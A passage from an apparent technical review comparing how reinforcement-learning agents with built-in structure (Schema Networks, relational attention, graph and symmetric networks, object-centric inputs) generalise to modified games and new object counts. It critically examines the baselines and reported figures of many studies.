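The Schema Network did about as well with a raised paddle or an added wall as it did on the standard game. It also juggled three balls almost perfectly, a modest extrapolation from one ball. This works because the rule for a ball hitting the paddle is the same however many balls there are.

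Another experiment tested whether the agents had learned what causes rewards. In training, bricks were placed at random, with six colours giving +1 and two colours giving −1. At test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network scored 5.77, A3C with entities 1.55 and A3C with images only −3.80. However, in an earlier, anonymous draft of *Schema Networks* (2017), A3C with images only scored 5.95, close to the Schema Network's 6.34, and A3C with entities scored −1.75. Both versions describe the same amount and kind of training for A3C. Unless something unreported changed, A3C's results on this test vary too much to show whether it learned which bricks to avoid.

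### What the comparison with A3C leaves open

The most serious gap in the Breakout table is the lack of an A3C score on the standard game. An agent that plays the original game badly will probably play the variants badly too, and its low scores there would not be evidence about generalisation. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post on the company's website, describes A3C as reaching expert scores on the original game but gives no number. The table also has no score for a random agent, so it is unclear whether A3C's 0.60 with the raised paddle is better than moving at random. The averaging, however, favours A3C, because Kansky and colleagues averaged only the best two of its five training runs but all five of the Schema Network's.

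Vicarious reports both missing figures for a version of Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at aliens and shelters behind bunkers.

| Version | A3C | Schema Network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2 | 46.5 | −8.65 |
| One alien | 6.94 | 9.7 | 7.45 |
| Two aliens | 6.06 | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 | 45.4 | −9.19 |

A3C learned this game nearly as well as the Schema Network did. With the bunkers raised, A3C kept about 83 per cent of its advantage over random play and the Schema Network kept 99 per cent, a much smaller gap than in Breakout. The one-alien version is a poor test of either agent, since random play beat A3C and came within about two points of the Schema Network.

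In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) trained PPO agents on a rebuilt version of Breakout for 10 million and 50 million steps, 50 and 250 times A3C's 200,000 frames. The better agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. When they launched the ball at angles the agents might never have met, both agents coped well unless the ball travelled horizontally and so never reached the paddle. However, the agents had not learned to aim. When Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel to the high-scoring space above, the agents kept sending the ball to their usual spots, one on the right side of the screen and the other in the centre. This supports Kansky and colleagues' view that ordinary deep RL agents do not adapt their aim to the layout, which matters for middle wall and random target. The results with new launch angles,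 though, make A3C's weak results with a raised paddle look less typical of well-trained agents.

Even with a stronger baseline, the experiment would not show how much the schemas themselves contribute. Kansky and colleagues gave A3C extra input channels marking the shapes on the screen and the parts of the paddle, which raised its average score in two variants and made little difference in the other two. Object information alone therefore does not explain the gap (a later section looks at such inputs for ordinary agents). But the Schema Network also has a model of the game and plans afresh in each new layout, while A3C has no model and does not plan. A neural network that learned to predict the same entities, combined with the same planner, might do as well. The experiment did not include that comparison, so its results support only the system as a whole.

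The test conditions also favoured a method that learns rules. The vision system made no mistakes, and the game was deterministic apart from details such as where the random target reappeared. The learner cannot handle identical rows of training data with different outcomes, so Kansky and colleagues removed them before training. The movement of the ball and the causes of reward stayed the same in every test. The anonymous draft of *Schema Networks* mentions a variant with moving obstacles that "required additional training to adapt to the new dynamics", but the published paper omits it.

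Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing blocks onto targets, can test whether a Schema Network trained on small puzzles also solves larger ones. Vicarious shows examples where it does, but gives no success rate.

### A second implementation

Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their own version of Schema Networks, which predicts only what changes between frames. One set of schemas predicts where an object will appear and another where it will disappear. After training on Breakout with one ball, the agent averaged a similar score with two balls without further training. This gives some independent support to the juggling result, though they also supplied the type of object at every pixel. They compared the agent's learning speed with only one run of DQN and did not test DQN with two balls.

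After clearing some of the bricks, their agent sometimes could not find another reward within its planning window, so it had no goal. It also learned schemas that made an event depend on an action when the two had only happened together in training. To work around these false rules, Gorodetskiy and colleagues changed the planner to first try explanations that need no action. A schema can therefore be a coincidence that the training data never contradicted, although Kansky and colleagues describe schemas as causal.

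Gorodetskiy and colleagues also note that applying a schema at every pixel is equivalent to a convolution, which applies one filter across a whole image. Ordinary deep RL agents that learn from images usually have convolutional layers, so they share part of this bias.

### Rules written by language models

Newer systems have a large language model (LLM) write the rules as computer programs, which can express more than an AND of yes-or-no conditions. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, who cite Schema Networks as a related earlier model, generate hundreds of small programs, each for one regularity, such as the player dying on contact with a skull. Each program gives a probability distribution pᵢ over what comes next, and the model multiplies them:

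p(next) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(next)^θᵢ

A program that makes no prediction about an object gives every outcome the same probability, so it does not affect the product. The learner fits the weights θᵢ to recorded play and deletes programs with very low weights. Because the predictions are probabilities, the model can represent chance events, which the original schema learner could not.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the system under 1,000 frames each of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which rewards are very rare. They then tested it on a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and on a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map and more enemies and ladders. It saw no demonstrations of the altered games, though the agents could train for up to 3,000 steps before evaluation. In Pong, where −21 is a complete defeat, the system scored −12.33 in the original game and −13.67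 in the altered one. The drop was small, but both scores are clear defeats. After 20 million steps, PPO scored 17.00 in the original and 1.33 in the altered game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO never scored, the system succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original map and four of nine on the altered one.

The approach still required perfect object detection, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the detector by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. *Mind-Studio* (2026) raises a different objection to models of this kind, arguing that a collection of local rules can reproduce observed changes without describing a complete mechanism. It proposes instead a single program that tracks each object's identity and the order of updates.

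*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the rules or the planning matter more, though it shares little with Schema Networks except the name and the general idea. An LLM agent writes a program describing an unfamiliar game, checks it against everything observed so far and uses it to search for a plan. The system was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where the score combines the levels completed and the number of actions taken relative to human beginners. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent with this system and 58.7 per cent in an ordinary coding set-up.

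Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on the ten hardest games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The full version scored 72.9 per cent. It scored 59.2 without the planning tools and 58.8 with prose notes instead of a program. An accurate model of the game is not enough on its own. In one level, the program had correctly predicted all 252 earlier observations, but the agent without planning tools needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full version. The score with prose is harder to interpret because a planner cannot run prose, so the change probably removed automatic planning as well. The agent also learns each game as it plays, so these figures measure how well it reuses rules on later levels of the same game, whereas Kansky and colleagues tested transfer without further training.

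### When the objects behave differently

The Breakout tests all kept the objects' behaviour and the agent's goal the same. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, handle new goals by making the predicted reward depend only on the symbolic part of a learned model. The agent can then adapt to a new reward without more experience, as long as the same symbols can express that reward.

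Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, tested changes in how things behave, using variants of a survival game where, for example, cows attack or stone yields diamonds. Their rules refer to roles, such as "a source of some material", rather than to stone or trees. During each episode, the agent revises its estimates of which object has which role and what it yields, while the rules themselves stay fixed. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot testing allows this kind of adjustment within an episode. The table gives average rewards when a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, chooses the actions.

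| What changed | LLM without rules | Rules with fixed roles | Rules with revised roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Survival settings | 2.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| What each task requires | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

When only the terrain changed, the case closest to a new Breakout layout, the fixed rules transferred very well and revising them added nothing. When the task requirements changed, the fixed version did no better than an LLM with no rules. Rules tied to particular objects also did poorly. WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole game and kept revising it during the tests, averaged 2.5 over all seven variants, compared with 6.5 for the full RoleWorld system.

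Planning made a large difference here too. When Xiao and colleagues had a hand-designed planner choose the actions instead of the LLM, using the same rules, the average rose from 6.5 to 12.2. They tested only changes that the existing roles could describe, so an object that behaved in an entirely new way would still need a new rule.

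## Relational attention tested on longer and recombined puzzles

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that takes pixels as input and can relate things at opposite ends of the screen. Its inductive bias comes from one part of the network, a relational module that uses the same learned function to compare every pair of image cells. Unlike a Schema Network, the agent has no model of the game and no planner.

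### From image cells to a policy

Two convolutional layers first turn the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. The agent adds each cell's x and y coordinates to its list, scaled to run from −1 to 1. It treats every cell as an entity, whether the cell contains an object or bare floor, and receives no labels identifying the objects.

The relational module then applies self-attention. From each entity's numbers it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one entity's query with another's key measures how relevant the second is to the first, and the value is the information that passes between them. For all entities at once,

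A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The agent runs two to four copies of this calculation ("heads") in parallel, each with its own learned weights, so different heads can pick up different relations. A small network, the same for every entity, processes the heads' combined result, and the module adds the network's output to the entity's original numbers.

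That makes one attention block, which the module can repeat with the same weights. After the first pass, each entity carries information about others, so a second pass can capture relations among three or more. After the last block, the agent keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the cells. This max-pooling leaves one vector, from which a few ordinary layers compute the action probabilities and an estimate of the return.

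### One key and two locks

Suppose a room contains a blue key, a blue lock and a red lock. (Here "key" means the object, and "key vector" means the key used in attention.) Suppose also that training has produced two-number vectors, in which the first number stands for blue and the second for red, and that the blue key's query is (2, 0).

| Entity | Key vector | Score | Weight | Value (position) |
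|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue lock | (2, 0) | 2.83 | 0.89 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Red lock | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.05 | (−0.6, 0.4) |
| Blue key itself | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 0) |

The blue lock's score is (2·2 + 0·0)/√2 = 2.83. Since e^2.83 is 16.9 and e^0 is 1, its weight is 16.9/(16.9 + 1 + 1) = 0.89. The blue key's entity therefore receives

0.89·(0.8, 0.2) + 0.05·(−0.6, 0.4) + 0.05·(0, 0) ≈ (0.68, 0.20)

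which is close to the position of the blue lock. Moving that lock across the room would change its value but not its weight, because its key vector contains only colour.

The built-in assumption is that the same function works for every pair, however far apart its two members are. A convolution also reuses its weights across the image, which *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (2018) calls a "spatial inductive bias". But a convolution has separate weights for "one cell to the left" and "one cell up", and each layer with a 3×3 filter carries information only one cell further.

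The architecture makes the general solution easy to express, but the network still has to learn everything else in the example, including that blue goes with blue and that position should not affect the comparison. It could instead learn a separate association for each colour, or one that works only at the distances it saw in training.

### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed the puzzle Box-World to require this kind of comparison. The agent moves around a room of 12×12 pixels that contains a loose key and several boxes. Each box is two adjacent pixels. The right pixel shows the colour of the box's lock, and the left pixel shows its contents, usually another key. A key opens one lock of its own colour and is then used up. One box contains a gem worth 10 points. Opening each box on the way to the gem earns 1 point, while opening a wrong box loses 1 point and ends the level.

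The agent can't rely on matching colours alone, because its key may fit two boxes and it has to work out which one starts a chain that ends at the gem. A single attention block was enough when the wrong branches were one box long, but the agent needed more blocks when they were three boxes long. This would make sense if each block lets the agent follow the chain a little further.

In the training levels, the agent had to open one to four boxes. Zambaldi and colleagues built the control agent by replacing the relational module with three to six blocks of ordinary convolutions and keeping the rest of the design, including the max-pooling. They then tested both agents, without further training, on longer puzzles and on levels that needed a key-lock combination that was never required to reach the gem in training.

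| Levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 to 4 boxes | Over 98% solved | Under 75% |
| 6 boxes | Over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| New key-lock combination | 97% | 13% |

The control agent was already much worse in training, so the test scores alone do not separate better learning from better transfer. For a rough estimate, suppose an agent opens each box correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the four training lengths are equally common. Solving 75 per cent of the training levels then implies a p of about 0.89, which predicts 49 per cent on six boxes and 30 per cent on ten. The control actually solved 5 per cent on six boxes, which this model would predict only if the agent had solved about a third of its training levels. For the relational agent, 98 per cent in training predicts 92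 per cent on ten boxes, not far from the reported figure. Real boxes are not independent, but the control's score seems to fall too steeply to be explained by the same error rate repeated over more boxes.

The recombination test is milder than it sounds, because the withheld combinations did occur in training, though only on wrong branches, where opening the box always lost the agent a point. The test put these familiar pairs on the correct path. The control agent may have learned to avoid them, which would explain its 13 per cent even if it could match keys with locks.

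Zambaldi and colleagues also examined the attention weights and found that, in one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, much as in the example above. Keys and locks share a colour in the image, so the network might have learned only to match colours. But when the researchers replaced the colours with arbitrary codes, keys still attended to the right locks, so the module can also learn pairings that are not visible in the image.

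### Changing the number of units in StarCraft II

The relational module made much less difference in StarCraft II, a strategy game where the player commands many units. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents on seven mini-games, each isolating a part of the full game.

| Mini-game | Relational agent | Control agent | Human grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | 177 |
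| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 736 | 602 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 133 |

The relational agent clearly leads in only one game, Defeat Zerglings And Banelings. The control agent is about 3 per cent ahead in Collect Minerals And Gas, although the paper's text describes the relational agent as equal or better in all seven games. Both agents far outscored earlier ones in several games, which Zambaldi and colleagues attribute to changes both share, such as a better training algorithm and longer training.

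These scores all come from the games the agents trained on. To test transfer, Zambaldi and colleagues took agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines and had them control between one and ten. Among medium-sized networks, the best training run of the relational agent transferred better than the control. But the results varied widely from run to run, and the advantage shrank with larger networks. Zambaldi and colleagues conclude that the effect in StarCraft II needs more research.

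### Graph networks with more blocks and more lava

Attention is a form of graph network, in which entities exchange messages along the links between them. Self-attention links every entity to every other, and the attention weights set the strength of each link. Such a network accepts any number of entities, so it suits a robot that has to handle a varying number of objects.

In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, starting with one block and adding another each time it mastered the current number. The attention-based agent reached 75 per cent success on six-block towers after 30 million steps. An earlier method that used human demonstrations had reached 32 per cent after 2.3 billion steps. An agent that had learned to stack N blocks could usually stack N + 1 without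 more training, but success fell sharply beyond that. Taller towers are harder to keep steady, which probably explains part of the drop, since the same agents did better with extra blocks arranged in several shorter towers.

The pyramid results are harder to explain by relational attention. Agents trained on four-block towers built five- and six-block pyramids better than agents trained on six-block towers did. Li and colleagues suspect that the longer training made the agent too prone to place blocks directly above one another. If so, a relational network can still overfit to the relations it was trained on. It is unclear how much the network itself contributed to transfer, because the baseline without attention never learned to stack six blocks and so could not serve as a comparison.

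*Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks* (2022) has a similar problem. It reports that a robot trained to push an object to a target among two distractors still succeeded with more distractors. The standard network used for comparison has a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with a different number of objects, so its failure could be predicted without a test.

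In *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), the robot learned by copying expert demonstrations, not by trial and error, but the comparison is still useful because all the networks could accept new numbers of objects. They were trained on packing and unpacking three or four blocks. All three types of graph network then built a six-block pyramid every time. In a harder test, the robot had to rearrange the contents of two closed boxes, and the success rate was 0.585 with a graph convolutional network, 0.760 with attention and 0.955 with GraphSAGE. Using a graph was evidently not enough to ensure success on this test, and attention was not the most successful way of using one.

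The cleanest of these comparisons is by Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Grid-to-Graph*, because their networks performed equally well in training. They used LavaCrossing, a grid maze with rivers of lava that the agent has to cross through gaps. The designer supplies the relations between cells, such as "left of", "adjacent to" and "in the same row or column", and the network learns a weight matrix W for each relation r. A cell a, with features xₐ, is updated by

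x′ₐ = σ( W₀xₐ + Σᵣ Σ_b W_r x_b / c )

where b runs over the cells that have relation r to a, c is their number, and σ is a nonlinear function. Jiang and colleagues trained on mazes with two rivers and tested on mazes with three. They also tried a version without gaps, where the only way across was a pair of portals.

| Network | Two rivers (training) | Three rivers | Portals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.958 | 0.790 | 0.040 |
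| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.158 |
| Relational graph network | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.096 |

The figures are average returns over five training runs. With a third river, the convolutional network lost 17.5 per cent of its return and the relational one lost 1.7 per cent. Better learning cannot explain this difference. All three networks failed on the puzzles with portals, even though Jiang and colleagues gave the second and third networks new links joining each portal to the other side. The bias towards spatial relations helped when the puzzle had more of the same obstacle, but hardly at all when it introduced a new way of moving.

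The convolutional network also differed in its last stage, where it passed each cell's features to the final layers separately, which ties them to absolute positions. The relational network used max-pooling instead. Jiang and colleagues examined this choice on five small Atari-style games and got mixed results, but they did so only in training. Some of the gap in LavaCrossing may therefore come from the pooling.

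Larger test environments can be easier than the training environment. In a monster-fighting game, the relational network's win rate rose from 86.3 per cent in the 6×6 rooms where it trained to 96.6 per cent in 10×10 rooms, because the agent had more space to dodge.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

A symmetry is a more specific assumption about relations. If a maze and its goal turn by 90 degrees, the right move turns with them. A network f is equivariant when it satisfies this automatically:

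f(g·s) = g·f(s)

for every state s and every rotation g. It is invariant when the output stays the same, f(g·s) = f(s), which suits a spaceship steered by "turn left" and "thrust". An agent with the right symmetry should be able to handle a rotated level without having trained on one.

For most of its history, research on symmetric RL agents did not test generalisation directly. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) observes that earlier agents of this kind typically demonstrated faster learning. The paper guarantees that its model's predictions of what happens next carry over exactly to rotations outside the training data, and so does the agent's behaviour if the planner has the same symmetry. It also describes γ-World, a model of multiplayer games that treats the players as interchangeable and generalised from two players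 to four without retraining.

In *SiT*, Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara (2024) built symmetry into attention and tested it on new levels of four Procgen games. CaveFlyer is the only one with this symmetry, meaning that rotating the whole image leaves the correct action unchanged. The scores below run from roughly 0 (no skill) to 100 (the best achievable), and the middle row averages the published scores for StarPilot, Fruitbot and Chaser.

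| Test levels | Small convolutional | Plain attention | Symmetric convolutional | SiT | Large convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | 4.0 | −1.8 | 13.4 | 59.7 | 18.0 |
| Other three games | 39.2 | 8.5 | 35.2 | 45.6 | 58.3 |
| All four | 30.4 | 5.9 | 29.8 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

SiT has about 66,000 weights, the small convolutional network 79,000 and the large one 620,000. SiT's slight lead over the large network in the overall average comes entirely from CaveFlyer, the game that fits SiT's symmetry assumption. The large network trained with data augmentation that included rotations, so in CaveFlyer the built-in symmetry did better than a bigger network with augmentation.

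Symmetry alone does not account for the 59.7. The symmetric convolutional network, which has rotations and flips built in, scored 13.4, and an equivariant version of SiT scored 4.6, so the choice between invariance and equivariance, or some other design detail, must matter a good deal. Plain attention is also a weak baseline. Weissenbacher and colleagues note that attention networks need different training settings from convolutional ones, and that a proper search for those settings would have taken too much computation.

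A symmetry that holds almost everywhere can still do damage. In a grid world with a wall on one side, rotating the agent and its goal may put the wall in the way. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, show how the error spreads. If the false symmetry causes an error of at most δ in one update of the value estimates, the final estimates can be wrong by up to

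δ / (1 − γ)

which is 100 times δ when the discount factor γ is 0.99. As they added obstacles, a strictly symmetric DQN agent deteriorated much faster than an ordinary one. On a task with a realistic robot arm, strictly symmetric agents became unstable or collapsed.

To limit the harm from a wrong symmetry assumption, Chang and colleagues train a symmetric and an unconstrained network side by side, with a learned switch that selects the unconstrained one wherever predictions made with and without the symmetry disagree. This agent's performance held up as the number of obstacles increased. All these results come from the environments the agents trained in, so they show how a wrong bias harms learning, but not how the switch would behave in an unfamiliar layout.

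### Attention with fewer connections

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, compared Zambaldi and colleagues' design with a convolutional network on ten Procgen games. They used the standard Procgen split, which is a weaker shift than Box-World's longer puzzles. On average over ten runs, plain attention did better than the convolutional network on new levels in seven games and worse in CoinRun, StarPilot and Chaser.

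Their own version removes most of the connections. For each pair of entities, a second set of queries and keys gives the probability of keeping the link, and the network samples a mask of zeros and ones. Training adds the penalty

(α − a/μ)²

where a is the number of open paths through the network, μ the largest possible number and α the target fraction, here 0.05. The result combines a relational bias with a restriction on information, rather like the bottleneck described earlier. Horsch and colleagues argue that a separate network which masks parts of the image may itself fail on unfamiliar images, whereas each mask in the first attention layer depends on only two entities. In their experiments, masking the image scored lower on new levels than masking the links in all ten games.

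The table gives the return on training levels followed by the return on new ones.

| Game | Convolutional | Plain attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 → 2.19 | 5.33 → 3.85 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Leaper | 4.11 → 3.71 | 9.74 → 8.88 | 9.75 → 9.11 |
| Chaser | 7.80 → 6.12 | 3.19 → 2.71 | 9.33 → 8.73 |
| Maze | 9.26 → 4.69 | 5.78 → 4.88 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| Heist | 7.41 → 1.98 | 6.46 → 2.62 | 8.36 → 4.12 |

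Sparse attention had the highest score on new levels in nine of the ten games, all but CoinRun. Much of this advantage is better learning, although Horsch and colleagues present it as better generalisation. In Dodgeball the training score more than doubled along with the test score, and in eight of the ten games the generalisation gap was wider with sparse attention than with plain attention. The comparison with the convolutional network in Leaper has the same problem, because that network barely learned the game.

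Scores on new Maze levels improved little, which Horsch and colleagues expected because finding a route requires looking at most of the maze. The Heist scores may not reflect skill, since neither the convolutional network nor plain attention matched the 3.15 of Keshari's random policy on new levels, although the two evaluations may differ in their details.

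## Object-based inputs tested on modified games and new object counts

Zambaldi and colleagues' relational agent treated every patch of the screen as an entity because it had no information about where the objects were. A more direct approach is to give an ordinary agent information about the objects, either alongside the pixels or in place of them. Kansky and colleagues tried this early on by giving A3C entity channels in Breakout, which helped only sometimes. Later experiments cover many more games, and their results depend heavily on how the objects are represented to the agent.

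### Objects from memory or a detector

Atari games store the positions of their objects in memory, so a program can read them without analysing the screen. In environments that don't provide these positions, a detector has to find the objects in each image.

Detected objects can be passed to the agent as extra image channels. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds one channel for each detected object, so a colour image with *k* objects has 3 + *k* channels. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020) uses one channel per type of object instead. The alternative is a vector that lists each object's type, coordinates and speed.

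In either form, someone has to decide what counts as an object, and the agent cannot see anything they leave out. A detector can also miss an object or give it the wrong label. Most of the experiments below take exact object positions from the game or simulator, so they provide little evidence about detector errors.

### Objects learned without labels

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns to divide an image into objects without any labels. A network first turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of features. The method then creates a fixed number of slots, which are vectors with random starting values. Each slot has a query and each cell has a key and a value, as in self-attention, but here the slots compete for the cells. The share of cell *i* that goes to slot *s* is

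w(i, s) = exp(q_s·k_i/√d) / Σ_t exp(q_t·k_i/√d)

where *t* runs over all the slots, so the shares of each cell add up to 1. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the cells' values:

u_s = Σᵢ w(i, s)·vᵢ / Σᵢ w(i, s)

Suppose there are two slots and three cells, one showing a ball and two showing a paddle. The scores below are the exponents in the formula.

| Cell | Score, slot A | Score, slot B | Share, slot A | Share, slot B |
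|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Left half of paddle | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Right half of paddle | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The ball makes up 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27 + 0.27) = 62 per cent of slot A's average, and the paddle makes up 92 per cent of slot B's. A small network uses these averages to update the slots, and the calculation repeats a few times, which usually sharpens the division between slots. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots alone, and training adjusts the whole system to reduce the decoder's errors.

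This avoids labelling but can fail in other ways. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that the slots may swap objects from one frame to the next, so they start each frame's slots from the previous frame's. They also have to fix the number of slots in advance. They train the slots on images from a random policy and then freeze them, so an object that appears only after skilful play might never be in the training images. Current methods do not yet reliably separate the objects in complex, realistic scenes, and Vakhitov and colleagues consider this a major barrier to using their agent in the real world.

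*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) avoids fixed slots by using a segmentation model that finds objects from text descriptions, so the number of objects the agent receives can vary. Brown and Berseth tested it on eight tasks with twelve kinds of visual change and report gains of 15 to 88 per cent.

### Recoloured and simplified Atari games

HackAtari is a collection of modifications to Atari games, many of which make the game easier for a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) used it to test agents that had learned the standard games from pixels. Each entry in the table gives the score on the standard game, then on the simplified one. C51 is a variant of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average.

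| Simplification | DQN | C51 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars parked at the edge | 27.1 → 8.6 | 34.0 → 33.1 | 31.8 → 7.3 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stay still | 2,409 → 41 | 3,613 → 0 | 47 → 10 |
| Pong, opponent rests after its shot | 21.0 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → −4.4 |

With the cars parked, the chicken only has to walk straight across the road, but two of the three agents rarely got it across. C51 performed well under two of the changes, so learning from pixels does not always lead to this failure. PPO's result in Frostbite is uninformative because PPO had barely learned the standard game.

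Blüml and colleagues then trained PPO on the standard versions of twelve games, using different inputs. Object masks black out the background but keep each object's appearance, while object channels show only where each type of object is.

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Object channels | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours for both players | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
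| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
| Pong, opponent rests after its shot | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |

The four visual changes barely affected the agent that used object channels. This was almost guaranteed as long as the extractor still recognised the recoloured objects, because a channel of ones and zeros contains no colour. Object masks remove the background but keep the objects' colours, and this was not enough to make the agent robust. The vector also contains no colour, but the agent using it played Breakout and Amidar badly even without these changes.

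The Pong result is more interesting because the picture looks the same and only the opponent's behaviour changes. In the standard game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching that paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Blüml and colleagues think that object masks and channels discourage this shortcut because a convolutional network easily relates things that are close together, and the ball comes close to the agent's own paddle.

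In a later paper, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) conclude that object channels substantially improve performance on altered games without additional training. They also found that adding the channels to the pixels works better than using pixels alone, so an agent can keep the full image and still benefit.

### Positions relative to the player

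The vector fails in Pong even though it contains the exact positions of the ball and both paddles. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem with such vectors is the choice of coordinates. In the game Asterix, for example, the player collects cauldrons. A player at row 1, column 0 should move right to reach a cauldron at row 1, column 5, and so should a player at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). In absolute coordinates, these are different inputs, so the agent has to learn the response twice. Subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) in both cases.

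In general, they choose one object as the anchor and describe every other object by

Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor

and do the same for its velocity. Shifting the whole scene by *b* changes nothing, since (pᵢ + b) − (p_anchor + b) is still Δpᵢ. If the anchor has a heading, they also rotate the coordinates so that its heading always points the same way.

They compared relative and absolute coordinates in a transformer and a simple fully connected network on 13 Atari games. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to human play. The losses cover ten of the games and are percentages of each agent's original score, measured from the lowest possible score.

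| Agent | Score on standard games | Loss when the screen shifts | Loss on HackAtari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |
| Fully connected, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Fully connected, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

Relative coordinates clearly beat absolute ones. The shifted-screen result follows from the subtraction, so it is only a check that the code works. The HackAtari result is better evidence, but the pixel agent also lost only 7 per cent there. On these modifications, good object inputs were about as robust as pixels, and bad ones were much less robust.

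When the opponent in Pong was hidden, the fully connected network's score fell from 18 to −19 with absolute coordinates but stayed at 18 with relative ones. This supports Blüml and colleagues' idea that the agent needs an easy way to relate the ball to its own paddle, but it also shows that relative coordinates can provide this without an image-like input.

The anchor must also be an object that matters for the decision. Derstroff and colleagues built a chasing game, Tag, in which the player must catch one moving target among five distractors. With the player as the anchor, the relative transformer made 22.4 catches per episode, compared with 1.8 for the absolute one. The relative transformer made only 0.7 with a distractor as the anchor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark. The player is probably a better anchor because the input then directly contains the target's direction and distance from the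 player. The input also stays the same when the whole scene shifts, but this cannot explain the player's advantage, because subtracting a landmark's position has the same effect.

Tag also provides a simple test with new numbers of objects. After training with five distractors, the relative transformer made 21.9 catches with none and 22.5 with ten. The distractors have their own type label, and the rules let the agent ignore them. The test is much harder when the agent has to handle every extra object and those objects can get in the way.

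### More cubes than in training

In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) froze a robot policy that could move one cube to a goal. Their system, WAVE, trains two further policies around it so that the robot can arrange many cubes.

A selection policy picks the next cube, and the skill receives a scene containing only that cube and its goal. The other cubes are still on the table, so a "warping" policy looks at the surroundings and adjusts the numbers going into and out of the skill. It changes each number *z* to

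z̃ = m·z + o

With m = 1 and o = 0, nothing changes. With m = 1 and o = 3 cm on a coordinate of the goal, the skill aims 3 cm to one side, which might take the gripper around a stack. With m = 0, the warping policy replaces the number.

The warping policy's input stays the same size regardless of the number of cubes. A small network scores each neighbouring cube on several features, and the policy keeps only the lowest score for each feature. A cube 5 cm away therefore gets the same scores in a scene with three cubes as in one with thirty.

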